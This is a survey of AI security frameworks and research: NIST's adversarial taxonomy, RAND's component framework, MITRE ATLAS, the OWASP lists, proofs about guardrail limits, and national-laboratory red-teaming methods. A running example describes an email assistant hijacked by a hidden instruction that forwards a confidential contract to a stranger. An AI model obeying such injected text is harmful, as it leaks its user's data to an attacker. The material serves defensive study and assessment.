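The taxonomy covers only failures that somebody causes on purpose. Vassilev and colleagues exclude design and implementation flaws that do harm without an adversary, so the taxonomy leaves out the programming error that led Copilot to summarise confidential emails. They also call their terms and definitions a starting point, not an exhaustive list. An assessor who has tried every attack in the index has covered the literature up to the taxonomy's publication, but cannot conclude that no other attack would work.

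*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a joint draft by NIST and MITRE that was never finalised, arranged the field into attacks, defences and consequences. NIST replaced it in March 2023 with a draft of the present taxonomy and published the final version in January 2024. For the March 2025 edition, NIST restructured the part on generative AI to reflect how businesses were using it, and added the index. By then, according to Vassilev, a search had found more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning since 2021.

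The March 2025 edition covered agent security in less than a page. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on agents and how to mitigate them. Besides the general index, it has a new one for attacks on agents. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026.

Like other recent federal documents, the draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". NIST may revise the draft after the comments, so anyone who needs stable identifiers has a reason to stay with the March 2025 edition for now.

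### RAND's framework of components

In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) start with the system instead of the attacker. They follow a generative AI system from its training data to the interfaces people use, and map where and how vulnerabilities arise.

In the mail assistant, tokenisation splits an email's text into tokens and converts them to numbers. A stack of transformer layers then combines information from different tokens until the model can predict the next one. The retrieval component and the context window, which holds the text the model works from, are closer to the user. The assistant also has prompt boundaries, which should separate the developer's instructions from everything else. Examining these parts separately can reveal flaws that are easy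 to miss in the product as a whole. For example, a filter that checks characters may pass a message that the model interprets differently because it receives tokens.

Alhajjar and colleagues identify 31 classes of vulnerability, or weaknesses in the CWE's terms. They trace most of these to how models learn, what the data contain and trade-offs in optimisation, rather than to coding mistakes.

Alhajjar and colleagues find that training data present the greatest overall risk of any component. Poisoned or unverified data can create a weakness during development that spreads to every deployment of the model and has a lasting effect on its behaviour. They also consider the user-facing side a major point of exposure, because attackers can put text into the context window or the retrieval component, or try to cross a prompt boundary. They want security teams to prioritise training data, context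 windows and retrieval, where they found the most serious vulnerabilities.

The argument for putting training data first is mainly about how far the damage would spread, and there is less evidence about how often poisoning happens. The documented poisoning cases in NIST's taxonomy involve systems that kept learning after release, and experiments on pretraining suggest that planting a behaviour useful to an attacker is much harder than making a model produce gibberish. The ranking is also more useful to developers, who can check where their data came from, than to a company that rents a mail assistant. That company did not choose the training data and usually cannot inspect it, so it would do better to start with retrieval and permissions.

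The RAND report's other main finding is that many of the vulnerabilities can be only partly patched. Lohn and Hoffman made much the same point about image classifiers in 2022, as did David C about prompt injection in 2025. Alhajjar and colleagues apply it across a whole generative system, and compare these flaws to architectural weaknesses in traditional computing, which can persist from one version to the next. They recommend that organisations treat some of the flaws as structural risks and reduce them through safeguards in the surrounding system, limits on what the model may do, and monitoring.

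This affects how an assessor should use the 31 classes. With ordinary software, a developer can work through a checklist of weaknesses until each one is fixed. If a weakness is only partly patchable, the assessor has to say how much of it remains, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. Alhajjar and colleagues therefore call for tests that account for chance, such as large-scale adversarial prompting, and for better logging, since existing tools miss many kinds of exploitation. They also want clear criteria for adding AI-specific weaknesses to existing catalogues such as CWE, which already has a few entries for AI.

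### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, is MITRE's public collection of information about how people attack AI. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of what intruders do in ordinary computer networks. Both are matrices. Each column is a tactic, a goal the attacker has at one point in an operation, such as reconnaissance (finding out about the target) or exfiltration (getting data out). The column lists techniques for achieving that goal, some of which have sub-techniques. ATLAS also lists mitigations, and its case studies describe attacks as sequences of techniques.

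This makes ATLAS most useful to people who investigate or rehearse attacks. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* classifies ATLAS as a source about adversaries, separate from sources about vulnerabilities or incidents. It describes ATLAS as better suited to operational use than general guidance is, because security teams can add it to the information they already collect about attackers. A team that already uses ATT&CK would also find the format familiar.

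MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in the September 2025 release of ATLAS. By November there were 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which takes the totals from MITRE's change log. ATLAS has grown since, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a continuing project in which 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, have helped MITRE expand it. The phase that ended with the April 2026 updates contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies, though the November totals may already include some of these. Any count should be given with its date, because ATLAS now has monthly releases.

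ATLAS grew from 66 techniques to 84 in two months. Much of the recent work went into agents and language models, which it had covered less fully, and MITRE's improved submission process made it easier for contributors to propose entries. The increase therefore doesn't measure a change in how vulnerable AI systems are.

Techniques also differ in how much evidence supports them. In September 2025, MITRE added a field for this called technique maturity. One of its levels, "feasible", means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Users can now filter the matrix by maturity, which helps because, as Smith and Ingram noted, attacks from the academic literature may fail in real conditions. ATT&CK draws on a much larger record of actual intruders. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports 227 techniques for business networks in the October release, which also describes 182 attacker groups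 and 61 campaigns across all its domains. That release added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK, so an assessor who wants to cover an attack from start to finish may need both catalogues.

### The OWASP lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. Its current list for language models is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which came out on 3 August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the entries in this order:

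1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Excessive agency means that an application can do more than its task requires or can act with too little supervision. Unbounded consumption means that someone can run up the operator's costs or exhaust its computing capacity. Vectors and embeddings are the lists of numbers that many retrieval components use to find relevant documents. Improper output handling means passing the model's output to other software without checking it, which can turn a bad answer into an ordinary web vulnerability.

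A list of this kind is for setting priorities. It always has ten entries, however many kinds of risk exist, and a risk can drop off because others have become more pressing. The order is what matters, and in earlier editions it came from practitioners' opinions. For 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) tested such opinions against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in the project's announcement, said that expert opinion and incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency, now in third place.

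They agree less about prompt injection. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an analysis by a security company, says that few recorded incidents involve it and that OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that companies already defend against prompt injection and shouldn't relax because the count is low. That may be right, but the count would also be low if incidents went undetected or unreported, or if experts had overestimated the risk. The incident data cannot distinguish between these explanations, so prompt injection's first place still depends on expert judgment. There are good reasons for that judgment, since the cause of the weakness remains and every new tool gives a model more untrusted text to read.

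OWASP ranks poisoning fifth, whereas Alhajjar and colleagues consider training data the riskiest component. The difference is smaller than it looks because OWASP's list is for people who build and run applications, most of whom use a model someone else trained, while their RAND framework also covers the model's development.

In December 2025 the OWASP GenAI Security Project released a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, for systems that plan and act with some independence. The 2026 list for language models refers to it. The two overlap because an application with excessive agency is usually an agent. The developers of the mail assistant would need to read both.

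### One email under several schemes

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares the coverage of ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists, and concludes that each covers only part of the problem. It gives NIST full marks for covering the life cycle and ATLAS no marks for covering systems with several agents or tools. It gives full marks in every category to Cisco's own framework, which has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques.

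In the comparison, Cisco assesses alternatives to its own product, and some of the marks are hard to justify. NIST's taxonomy gets only "partial" for AI security, which is its entire subject. ATLAS had added techniques for agents, developed with Zenity, three months before Cisco's report appeared. But Chang and colleagues are right that the schemes differ in what they cover, and a single case shows this better than the table does.

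Suppose a stranger sends an employee an email that contains a hidden instruction to forward a contract. The employee's AI assistant reads the email while preparing a summary, follows the instruction and sends the contract to the stranger.

| Scheme | Where the case belongs | What determines this |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy, March 2025 | Indirect prompt injection, under privacy | The attacker's goal |
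| RAND framework | Prompt boundaries, the context window or retrieval | The component with the flaw |
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection, followed by exfiltration | The order of the attacker's actions |
| OWASP list for language models | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency | The risks to the application |
| Cisco framework | Probably goal hijacking | The main objective of the technique |

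The case is one entry under NIST, a sequence in ATLAS and three entries under OWASP. Two firms that test the same assistant and find the same weaknesses will therefore report different totals if they use different schemes. Cisco's framework avoids multiple entries by assigning each technique to one objective. This makes counting easier but loses some information, because a technique often serves several objectives, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge.

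Small changes to the case also affect its classification differently across the taxonomies. If the hidden instruction makes the assistant report false payment details to the employee, the case moves from privacy to integrity in NIST's taxonomy, and OWASP's entry on disclosure no longer applies. The RAND classification stays the same because the same components have failed. If the company stops the assistant from sending mail, the injected instruction may still distort the summary, but the risk OWASP calls excessive agency is much smaller. The RAND classification of the injection again stays the same. The RAND framework describes the flaw well, but the company could not use it alone to judge how much safer it had become.

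The taxonomies disagree more when there is no attacker. Suppose the assistant forwards the contract because it misjudged what the employee wanted. NIST's taxonomy excludes such failures, and ATLAS does not cover them because it describes what adversaries do. OWASP's "excessive agency" category still applies, since the assistant had a permission it did not need. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, recommends assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and limiting what it can reach, which covers both the attack and the accident. A company that used only the lists of attacks could overlook the accident.

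The OWASP GenAI Security Project has tried to connect the schemes. Its 2026 list cites related entries in NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS and CWE, and the project has published a separate "crosswalk" to other security and compliance frameworks. These references help someone who knows one scheme navigate another, but readers cannot use them to convert one scheme's totals into another's, because an entry in one often corresponds to several in another.

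### Attacks and underlying weaknesses

Alhajjar and colleagues present their framework as a move beyond attack taxonomies, because a list of attacks grows whenever someone finds a new way to exploit an old flaw, and developers cannot tell from the list what to repair. NIST's index, for example, has separate identifiers for direct and indirect prompt injection, though both work because instructions and data enter the model as one sequence. A developer could block every known example of both without fixing that cause.

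*Threat Modeling for AI (2025)* makes a similar argument about method. An analyst who works from a list of attacks has to ask how someone could carry out each one against the design, and the findings for one attack may be of little help with the next. The paper therefore recommends starting from the system's assets, the things worth protecting. It adds that an ordinary software flaw can give attackers a way to influence the model, and that a flaw in the model can make an ordinary break-in worse. An analyst who considers only attacks on models would miss these combinations.

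*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* sorts 13 types of vulnerability by the layer of an agent in which they arise, partly because researchers use the names of attacks inconsistently. Engineers responsible for a layer can then see which vulnerabilities concern them. But the taxonomy still relies partly on attacks, since it distinguishes the types within each layer by attack mechanism and has to mark the attacks that spread from one layer to another.

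The objection is largely true of NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS, although both also list mitigations. It applies less to OWASP's list, which mixes weaknesses (excessive agency and improper output handling) with an attack (data poisoning) and a harm (misinformation). This is untidy, but a developer can act on most entries without knowing which kind they are.

It also makes sense to classify learned flaws by attack because people often disagree about the cause. Researchers have explained adversarial examples by non-robust features, by superposition and by the geometry of what a network recognises. A taxonomy of causes would have to choose between these explanations or change as opinion changed. It is much easier to establish whether an altered picture fooled a classifier, so NIST's entry for such attacks can stay the same whichever explanation turns out to be right. Testers also usually have to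 attack a model to find out whether it has the weakness.

The case for classifying by weakness is stronger once testing is over. If twenty different emails all get the assistant to forward a contract, a report organised by attack could list twenty findings, though the developer may have only one problem to fix. An assessor should therefore record the attack that worked, the component that let it in and the permission that made it harmful. Careful assessors may still disagree about the component, since the contract email could go under prompt boundaries, the context window or retrieval. A simple way to find out how much this matters would be to have several assessors sort the same set of flaws and compare the results.

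## Can the weaknesses be removed?

Specialists who say a weakness cannot be fixed may mean that no defence can ever be complete, that no known defence is complete, or that a defence reduces the system's accuracy or usefulness too much. These claims need different evidence. Only a mathematical argument can rule out every possible defence, whereas testers can show that today's defences are incomplete by breaking them. RAND found that developers can only partly patch many flaws in generative systems, which would be true in any of the three cases. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof of the strongest claim, that no defence can be complete.

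### NIST's proof

Apostol Vassilev, the first author of NIST's taxonomy, concluded that no finite set of guardrails can protect an operator from every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters, rules and other safeguards meant to stop a system from answering forbidden requests. According to NIST's announcement, Vassilev reached this conclusion by extending a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel to AI. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

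The paper behind the announcement, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. It begins with an idealised system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Γ is the set of prompts that the operator's policy forbids. A checker C, which represents the guardrails, receives a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. The argument has four steps.

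1. Γ is infinite. If it were finite, it would have a longest member, but adding harmless text to that prompt would produce a longer one that is still forbidden.
2. Choose a number n. For a forbidden prompt x, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true for infinitely many prompts in Γ.
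3. Write a program that searches through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T. Only the number n changes from one version of this program to the next, and it takes about log₂ n bits to write down. The program's length is therefore about c + log₂ n for some constant c, which is less than n once n is large.
4. If the program ever output a prompt x, it would itself be a program shorter than n bits that outputs x, so T would be false. But the checker accepts only true statements, so the search never succeeds. For large n, T is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, and the checker cannot confirm it for any of them.

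Gregory Chaitin published this form of Gödel's theorem in 1974. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and Chaitin showed that a fixed set of rules cannot prove that any specific string's complexity exceeds a certain threshold. Vassilev applies the result to forbidden prompts and concludes that any policy will miss some adversarial prompts. A second theorem extends the claim to real systems, whose context windows limit prompt length.

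### What the proof does not show

The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. The statement the checker cannot verify is about the minimum length of a program that outputs a given prompt, whereas a filter only has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden.

The theorem is supposed to cover every policy, even a bad one such as forbidding every prompt that contains the word "password". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, and no checker can prove that any of them has a very high complexity. Yet a program of a few lines can block all of them and nothing else. The third step also has a problem. As written, it searches the forbidden prompts in order of length, which a program can do only if it can already tell which prompts are forbidden, and such a program would already be a perfect filter.

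The version for real systems has a further problem. When prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many forbidden ones, and short programs may be able to output all of them. T is then false for every forbidden prompt. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker does not accept T, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify. In principle, a filter could also enforce any finite policy by listing the forbidden prompts. Vassilev is right that nobody could test every string that fits into a modern context window, but this is a practical obstacle that does not depend on Gödel's results.

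Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's work and makes a similar jump. Hasan proves that, for large n, no fixed verifier can prove the combined statement "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n", and concludes from this that no verifier can certify every complex case that complies. But the verifier may fail only because it can't prove the part about complexity. For example, if the policy required an output to begin with a particular symbol, a verifier could certify any compliant output by checking its first symbol, however complex the output was.

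Vassilev's informal argument is more persuasive. Guardrails have to interpret requests, and language is ambiguous. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a cryptographer or a thief, and the context may not show which. A finite set of rules will probably always sort some such requests wrongly. This is a good reason to expect failures, but it doesn't prove that they are unavoidable.

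### Policies that no filter can enforce exactly

A narrower impossibility result does hold for filters on a model's outputs. A filter is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite string, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a given string is forbidden.

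An exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given string is forbidden. Such an algorithm could serve as the filter. Conversely, someone with an exact filter can test a string by running the model on one prompt after another, with different random choices, until it produces the string, and then checking whether the filter blocks it. This always gives the right answer eventually, so the policy is decidable. If a policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, because a programmer could correct a finite number of them with a list. A filter that lets nothing forbidden through must then block infinitely many permitted outputs.

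An algorithm can always check whether a text contains banned phrases, but none can predict for every possible program whether it will take a given action, such as deleting a file. A ban on programs that would ever delete a file is therefore undecidable. Amer and colleagues also prove that a ban on messages that would lead their reader to do harm is undecidable, but only for an idealised reader who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They state that this is not a theorem about persuading people.

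The theorem does not apply to a model whose outputs have a maximum length, as those of deployed models do. Such a model has finitely many possible outputs, so an exact filter exists in principle, although there may be no practical way to build it. The theorem also sets no minimum error rate. For any usual pattern of outputs, some filter blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted. But an attacker doesn't follow the usual pattern. If one use in a thousand comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, the expected harm per use is at least 1/2,000 of the harm caused by each success, even if the filter is nearly perfect for everyone else.

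Limited computing power is a separate obstacle. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models, any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The assumption about speed is realistic, because operators generally want a filter that uses less computing power than the model. The models are less realistic. Ball and colleagues constructed them for the proof and acknowledge that they behave in a contrived way, though they argue that contrived vulnerabilities in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The proof does not establish that Copilot's model is one of those that cannot be filtered efficiently.

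### The record of known defences

There is much better evidence that no known defence is complete. Published defences have often failed when researchers retested them against attackers who adapt to them. Methods for removing backdoors have also left some in place. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, including those with the strongest safeguards.

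Designers who state their threat model can keep their claims for a defence modest. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites each prompt according to a rule before the model receives it. The paper distinguishes attackers who do not know about the defence, attackers who know that it exists, and attackers who know the rule. The experiments used a fixed set of attacks, so they measured only how well the defence works against attackers who don't know about it, and the paper does not claim that it is robust against those who know the rule. A company that bought such a defence would have to keep the rule secret, or assume that the published results no longer apply once the rule leaks.

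This kind of evidence can go out of date if somebody invents a better defence. It also gives little indication of how hard the next attack will be. But it is enough for most decisions about a deployed system, because an operator can use only the defences that exist.

### What defences cost

In the competition that Lohn and Hoffman described, the winning defence made an image classifier much less accurate. One explanation is that ignoring non-robust features makes a classifier harder to fool but leaves it less information to use. Tsipras and colleagues proved that robustness and accuracy conflict in this way for one artificial kind of data. Photographs may be different, since people label them accurately without being fooled by faint noise, so the loss of accuracy may be partly due to current training methods.

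For language models, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. They give each prompt x a score f(x) for how unsafe the result would be, and call it safe if the score is below a threshold τ. A wrapper D might have three desirable properties:

- it is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites;
- it preserves usefulness, so D(x) = x for every safe prompt;
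- it is complete, so f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no wrapper can have all three properties if the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. In such a space, a series of safe prompts can approach a prompt whose score is exactly τ. The wrapper leaves each safe prompt unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves the prompt they approach unchanged, and is therefore incomplete. Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

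This guarantees only a small failure, a single prompt right on the threshold. Clearly unsafe prompts get through only if the score also rises steeply enough near the threshold. Continuity is also an odd requirement for text, because adding "not" can reverse an instruction. Bhatt and colleagues note that their theorems do not cover blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters or changes to the model's training. They do show that a developer who wants a smooth, complete wrapper must let it alter some harmless requests. In the extreme case, a wrapper that replaced every prompt with the same harmless one would be perfectly safe but useless.

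### Certified robustness

Some defences come with a proof that they work within a stated bound. For images, a well-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half, then no change smaller than

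R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The method works because a small change to the picture hardly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so a label with a large majority keeps it. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

The certificate covers every attack within the bound, including those nobody has thought of yet, which testing could never do. But the bound may be too small for a realistic attack. Salvatore and colleagues used small colour pictures, each made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 8/255 produces a change of size 1.7, which people would seldom notice but which is three times the certified limit. The certificate doesn't cover someone wearing a mask, and it guarantees only that the label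 will stay the same, not that it is correct. It also has a small chance of being wrong, because the operator estimates p from a sample of noisy copies. More noise can extend the bound, but it makes the pictures harder to classify.

Certifying the mail assistant in the same way is difficult. A certificate needs a distance measure under which nearby inputs should get the same treatment, but two emails that differ by one word may require opposite actions.

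### Limits on what injected text can do

Developers can get firmer guarantees against prompt injection from the software around the model than from the model itself. In an NCSC essay, David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which filters, markers and extra training cannot make fully reliable. Software that controls the assistant's tools does not have to interpret the text, because an attempt to send a message reaches it as a specific action.

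Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on actions exactly if the policy lists the forbidden actions and the monitor observes every action and can stop it. For example, the company could block all messages from the assistant to outside addresses. A stranger's email might still lead the model to try to forward a contract, but the message would not leave the company, however clever the email was.

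The guarantee fails if the assistant can send data out through a channel the monitor does not control. It also does not help when a permitted action has harmful content. If an injected instruction makes the assistant give an employee false payment details, the only action is displaying an answer, which the assistant is meant to do. To catch this, the monitor would have to judge the text, and it would then face the same problem as any other filter.

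A stricter design fixes the assistant's steps before it reads any untrusted text. One component plans the steps from the employee's request alone. A second, which has no tools, reads the mail and returns information that the software treats only as data. Injected text can still distort a summary, but it cannot add a step that sends a contract. However, if an employee asks the assistant to open an email from her manager and do what it says, the right steps depend on the email, so the assistant has to refuse or ask her to approve each one. David C mentions a proposed defence with limits of its own. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, its author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Whether this is acceptable depends on the job, and a company that mainly wants summaries would lose little.

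### Monitoring and updating

Vassilev recommends that organisations stop treating security as something they can finish before release. NIST's announcement describes three continuing tasks. Red teams try to find new adversarial prompts before attackers do, developers update the guardrails in response, and operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have.

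This advice does not depend on the proof. It is sensible as long as no known defence is complete, even if somebody may one day invent a perfect one. Vassilev adds that the theorem does not show attackers how to find prompts that work, and that a prompt that worked against the old rules may fail after an update. But an update has to cover more than the exact prompts a red team found, since attackers can vary them endlessly. As Lohn and Hoffman warned, a repair can also create a new weakness, so each update needs testing.

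There is some evidence that attacks now take more effort. For certain kinds of malicious request, the AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours. A criminal group can still easily afford several hours of an expert's time. Vassilev points out that once attackers find a vulnerability in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in other systems with the same weakness. To deter attackers, finding an exploit therefore has to cost more than they could gain from all the systems it works on.

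## How do national laboratories assess a whole system?

If no known defence is complete, anyone who relies on an AI system needs to know how much of each weakness remains in it and what an attacker could do as a result. They can't learn this by testing the model alone, because the damage also depends on the rest of the system. A red team is a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook how the models interact with their users and surroundings.

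Three US government efforts cover whole systems. Sandia National Laboratories has published a method for assessing them, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory has a research centre that carries out such assessments. Both are Department of Energy laboratories that contractors run for the government. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, is paying for attacks on vehicles and drones in field exercises.

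### Sandia's eight steps

Smith, Martinez and colleagues describe Sandia's method in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023). They adapt the usual red-team procedure to systems that depend on a machine-learning model. They assume someone will also carry out a conventional cybersecurity assessment.

In a set of slides on the method, *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components*, Smith (2023) distinguishes an assessment from a test. A tester compares a system with its requirements, while an assessor looks for vulnerabilities even in a system that meets every requirement. The mail assistant could pass every acceptance test and still send a contract to a stranger, because nobody had written a requirement about hidden instructions.

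| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal and scope | Available information about the system, access to it, and the concerns of the people who depend on it | Rules of engagement, threat models and a rated list of concerns |
| 2. Team | Specialists in machine learning, in attacks on it and in the system's field | One team to plan and carry out the assessment |
| 3. Information gathering | Documentation, interviews with developers and public sources | A list of possible risks, with the specialists' ratings |
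| 4. Discovery and scanning | The system itself | The places where someone could affect the model |
| 5. Vulnerability and performance assessment | Those places, the system's configuration and details of the model | Vulnerabilities, plans to exploit them and plans to test performance |
| 6. Exploitation and deployed performance | The plans from step 5 | The effects on the model and the rest of the system, and a note of what the team did not evaluate |
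| 7. Impact analysis | The recorded effects and the concerns from step 1 | The severity of each problem for the whole system, and possible remedies |
| 8. Report | The findings and records from all the steps | A report with recommendations, detailed enough for others to repeat the work |

First, the specialists and the stakeholders (the people who depend on the system) discuss what an attacker might want. The stakeholders rate each concern, so a company that feared losing contracts more than receiving bad summaries would steer the team towards attacks that could expose contracts. The team also notes the risks that will remain if it cannot access part of the system.

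The team gathers information before it touches the system. Smith warns that the team generally gets only documentation at this point. During discovery, it looks for configuration files and the data pipeline, the route data take to and from the model. Sometimes it also has to find out whether the product contains a machine-learning model at all.

Impact analysis most clearly separates this method from a test of a model. The team traces each flaw's effect on the model, then on the system, and then on the system's purpose. In the mail assistant, a hidden instruction might change the model's output, the software might then send a contract to a stranger, and the company might lose a negotiation. Someone who tested only the model would record only the first effect. If the team discovers gaps at this stage, it may go back to any earlier step.

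### Three assessments in parallel

The fifth and sixth steps each cover three assessments. In one, the team examines the infrastructure around the model, checking the software libraries for known vulnerabilities and looking at how the system stores and processes data. The team also considers whether an intruder could replace the saved model, alter its data or change a setting, such as the threshold at which the system acts. Lai and Spring pointed out that such an intruder doesn't need to craft clever inputs.

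Another assessment covers attacks on the model itself. Smith and colleagues divide these into evasion (adversarial examples), subversion (data poisoning), stealing the model or its training data, and misuse. The team prioritizes attacks that fit the threat model and the access it has. In the slides, Smith adds that the team should also consider each attack's ease, stealth, feasibility and effect. The four categories date from 2023 and have no obvious place for prompt injection, so a team assessing an agent would have to add it.

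The third assessment tests how well the model performs in the field, and it covers failures that involve no attacker, which NIST's taxonomy leaves out. The team compares the training data with data from the place where the system will work, reviews the source code and, if possible, independently retrains the model. It checks whether the model performs as well inside the full system as it does alone, and whether it does worse on important subgroups of the data. It also looks for concept drift, in which the data change after training and the model becomes out of date.

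Smith and colleagues provide a rubric for rating performance risks as low, medium or high. It covers the data, the evaluation of the model, its performance after deployment, and trust in its outputs. For a low-risk rating on trust, experts must have verified the model's explanations, its outputs must include a measure of uncertainty, and the model must have defences against attacks. Any one of these is enough for a medium rating. The rubric is lenient about defences, since it requires only that they be in place, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that defences have had limited success.

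### Why assessors need the training data

A deployed model results from many decisions that are difficult to reconstruct afterwards. Developers collect and label examples, filter and transform them, choose a type of model, adjust its settings and decide how to measure success. If a drone's recognition system misses vehicles in fog, assessors who have only the drone may not be able to tell whether the training pictures included fog, whether the developers' processing removed the useful detail, or whether the model learned the wrong pattern. Each problem would need a different repair. Poisoned training data are even harder to recognise by examining only the finished system.

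Smith and colleagues rate how much each assessment needs each component, from low to critical. The team cannot complete an assessment satisfactorily without every component rated critical for it.

| Component | Infrastructure | Performance | Attacks on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Low | Critical | Critical |
| Evaluation data | Low | Critical | Critical |
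| Source code for the machine learning | Medium | Critical | High |
| Trained model | Medium | High | Critical |
| Deployed machine-learning component | Critical | High | High |
| Operational environment | Critical | Low | Low |

Documentation is therefore never critical, though it is usually all the team has when it starts gathering information. A company that rents a mail assistant can't supply the training data or the trained model, so by Sandia's standard, a team working for that company could satisfactorily complete at most the infrastructure assessment, and only for the parts of the infrastructure it could reach. The rubric also treats missing data for evaluation as a high risk in itself.

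Smith and colleagues offer two partial solutions. Assessors can begin work before the system is deployed, while the developers and their records are still available. They can also use proxies for the datasets and the deployment environment. Proxies allow some testing, but a proxy dataset would not reveal what someone had planted in the original. The final report must therefore state what the team could not assess and what risk this leaves. Otherwise, a reader who finds no mention of poisoning cannot tell whether the team looked for it.

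The method is less specific about how to reach a conclusion. Smith and colleagues call it a starting point and give no example of a completed assessment. They do not say how many times to repeat an attack, although an attack on a learned flaw may succeed on some attempts and fail on others. They also give no rule for turning the ratings into a decision about whether to use the system, so two competent teams could follow all eight steps and give different advice.

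### Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research

Oak Ridge's Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research (CAISER) grew partly out of medical research. In an interview with the Defense Writers Group (2024), its founding director, Edmon Begoli, described a project in which researchers built models from veterans' health records. They had to work out whether they could share a model without exposing patients' data, and how far to trust a model downloaded from elsewhere when its answers might affect a decision about surgery. Begoli said that nobody could answer such questions properly at the time.

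Begoli also gave an example of what ordinary testing misses. Testers measure how well a face-recognition model recognises Begoli, but it was not yet standard practice to check whether someone had trained it to mistake Begoli for a colleague. Begoli was not sure that anyone had "a really broad and systematic way" to deal with the vulnerabilities inherent in AI models, and said this was why the centre exists.

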